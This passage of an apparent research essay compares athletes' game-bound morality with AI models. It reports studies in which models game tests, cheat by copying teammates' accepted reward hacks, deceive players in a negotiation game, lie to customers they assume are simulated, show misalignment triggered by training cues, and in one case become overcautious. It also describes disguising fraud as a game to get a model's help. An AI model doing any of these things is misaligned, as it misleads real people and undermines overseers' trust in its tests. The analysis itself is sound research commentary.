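The evidence for the licence hypothesis is also less consistent than Anthropic's results suggest. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on many kinds of programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other misconduct. The team then told a model that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable while continuing to reward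 it for cheating. Under the licence hypothesis, this combination should have done the most damage to its conduct elsewhere. The model kept cheating, but its other conduct didn't get worse.

That result shows that forbidden conduct does not always spread. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the learner's interpretation matters, because the model never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and may have treated it as irrelevant.

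### When the misconduct comes back

Even when permission keeps misconduct inside the game, the model may still be capable of it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time when their instructions included a line hinting at a loophole. Removing the line stopped almost all of the cheating, but the models still knew how to cheat.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call *conditional misalignment*, with broader misconduct. They trained models in ways that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, then added details from the training to otherwise unrelated questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

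| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes containing poison | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o on one part insecure code to four parts helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must fit a code template |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the user is preparing a class |

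The last row changes how the early test of the licence hypothesis should be read. The model trained on insecure code for teaching had passed the original tests because none of them mentioned teaching. Mentioning teaching led to hardly any misconduct in GPT-4o, so a legitimate purpose may still have contained the misconduct better in GPT-4o than in the other model.

One of their experiments comes close to lying in a game. The researchers instructed one model to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to answer everything else normally. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on that model's wrong answers, then asked it questions that were not trivia. With the instructions still present, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time, up from 0% before training.

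Those instructions permitted only false trivia, but the conduct inside the "game" was worse than that. It was as if a footballer learned to dive and then began stealing from opponents' lockers, but only during matches, so that nobody testing his honesty on a day without a match would notice anything wrong.

How a model learns also matters. When DeepSeek learned from wrong answers it had written itself, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the same change barely helped Qwen3-32B (15.1% instead of 16.1%). Training DeepSeek on another model's reasoning as well as its answers reduced the rate to 3.1%. In reinforcement learning, models learn from their own attempts and usually write out their reasoning, which may help explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic.

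In Anthropic's study, researchers gave the model ordinary safety training on conversations after it had learned to cheat. The model then behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained on some tests where it carried out tasks.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, conclude that inoculation leaves a bad trait in the model but ties it to the words of the training instruction. After one form of inoculation against reckless sports advice, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed that instruction. When Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented token that no user can type, the rate fell to 0.1%. The method also worked for reward hacking but failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' mistakes.

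Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting when training Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Mythos Preview. Conditional misalignment could therefore explain why Mythos Preview was fairly honest on MASK but deceived people in the vending machine simulation, but a simpler explanation is that lying made money in the simulation.

### What opens the bracket?

These models present the same problem as an athlete who behaves well until a match starts. Friends who know him only away from sport would judge him gentle, and they would be right about everything they had seen. Whether his conduct on the pitch matters to them depends on what else, besides a match, makes him act that way.

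The cue could be slight. In Buser and Dreber's experiment, competitive sentences made people less generous. If words like "win" and "rival" are enough, a sales contest at work might bring out some of what a player learned on the pitch. Most studies of bracketed morality only compare sport with school or university. Researchers could also test athletes on the same moral choice described once as a contest and once as a shared task.

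A cue can trigger a trained behavior in a model because it resembles the training instruction, even when its meaning differs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did. But many also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and when the models were trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it triggered the behavior.

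A footballer who hears "no match today" would hardly take it as a signal to start playing. But a developer relying on inoculation can't assume that the model will separate the game from other settings where a person would, and testing only ordinary conversations won't show where the model draws that line.

### Deception that the rules allow

A game can also elicit deception without special training. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified four-player version of the board game Risk. Each player has a secret goal of capturing two particular regions and sees only part of the board. Players can negotiate privately and send troops to help one another, but their agreements aren't binding and only one player can win.

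The researchers read the private reasoning of six Gemini, Grok and GPT models to identify deliberate deception. On average, the models deceived the other player in 20% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, did so in 31%. It also kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 65% for the human players, so a player can mislead others often and still keep most of its promises.

Instructing the models to deceive when necessary raised their deception rate from 21% to 83% and their share of wins from 22% to 33%. Without the instruction, they had evidently been lying less than would have helped them win. The cause was either reluctance to lie, even in a game that allowed it, or a failure to see the opportunity.

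O'Neill and colleagues say that the game led the models to deceive and betray in ways they would refuse if asked directly. Their experiments compare games with other games, so they don't measure how often the same models would refuse direct requests. The claim is plausible but needn't be alarming. A person who would refuse to deceive a colleague may happily lie to that colleague in a board game, and most people would consider that consistent.

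Someone can disguise a real task as a game. A fraudster who wants help misleading a supplier could present the supplier as a rival player and the false invoice as a move. A person would notice that the invoice was going to a real address, but a model may have only the fraudster's description.

### "It's only a simulation"

A model can also supply the excuse itself, by deciding that its customers are simulated and that lying to them therefore harms nobody. But in the vending machine test, Fable 5 still described price-fixing as wrong, and Fable 5.2's suspicions made it overcautious instead of ruthless.

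A model that suspects its situation is invented is often right, since developers train and test models on huge numbers of invented situations. But the text can look the same when the situation is real. Anthropic has had a Claude model run an actual snack business for its staff, and a refund request reads much the same whether a person or a program wrote it. Athletes, by contrast, can tell that a match is on from the pitch, the kit and the referee.

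Suppose a model lies to customers only when it is 95% sure they are simulated, and its confidence is accurate. One in twenty of the customers it lies to will be real, so if it lied in a million conversations, it would deceive 50,000 people. The opposite mistake, treating simulated customers as real, would lose the model some points on a test.

This is a good reason to train models to behave as if the consequences are real unless a person with the authority to say so has told them otherwise. A model could still bluff at poker under that rule, because the other players would have agreed to the game. The rule would not stop a fraudster with a convincing story, and a developer would still have to test whether the model follows it when it has privately concluded that no real people are involved.

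### Cheating that spreads through a team

Athletes also learn from their teammates what a game permits, regardless of the rule book. AI agents that share their work can learn from each other in a similar way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined the symbols in a mathematical conjecture so that the conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs.

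Safety incidents involving multiple AI agents raise the same question as rough sports, which may make boys rough or attract boys who already are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misconduct that seems to have spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have given them a justification for what they were already doing.

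Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed that difficulty by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

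In one experiment, approval only partly explained why agents copied a cheat. When a file marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it, and 68% still did when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. The file also showed them working code that passed an otherwise impossible test.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when an earlier cheat had not been marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. Similarly, a footballer who objects to diving may have less influence on teammates who have seen the referee award a penalty for it.

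This result is compatible with the reward-hacking study, where permission stopped misconduct from spreading, because the two experiments measured different things. Anthropic's researchers removed the permission and then looked for other kinds of misconduct, while Vaid's agents could still see the approval when they decided whether to cheat.

Vaid's results on new problems fit that distinction. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem, with no teammates' work to read. In the same conversation, where the earlier approval was still visible, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents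 followed the rule on the second.

These experiments did not change the models' weights, so the carry-over lasted only as long as the record of what had happened. It resembles a player getting rougher during a match more than a lasting change in character. Vaid did not test whether the carry-over would last longer if a company trained its next model on the accepted work, but it could.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the programming tests. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test rather than cheating. But it lied to suppliers about prices in the vending machine simulation. It may have learned that haggling is a game and programming tests are not, or Anthropic may have trained it harder against cheating on tests than against lying in negotiations.
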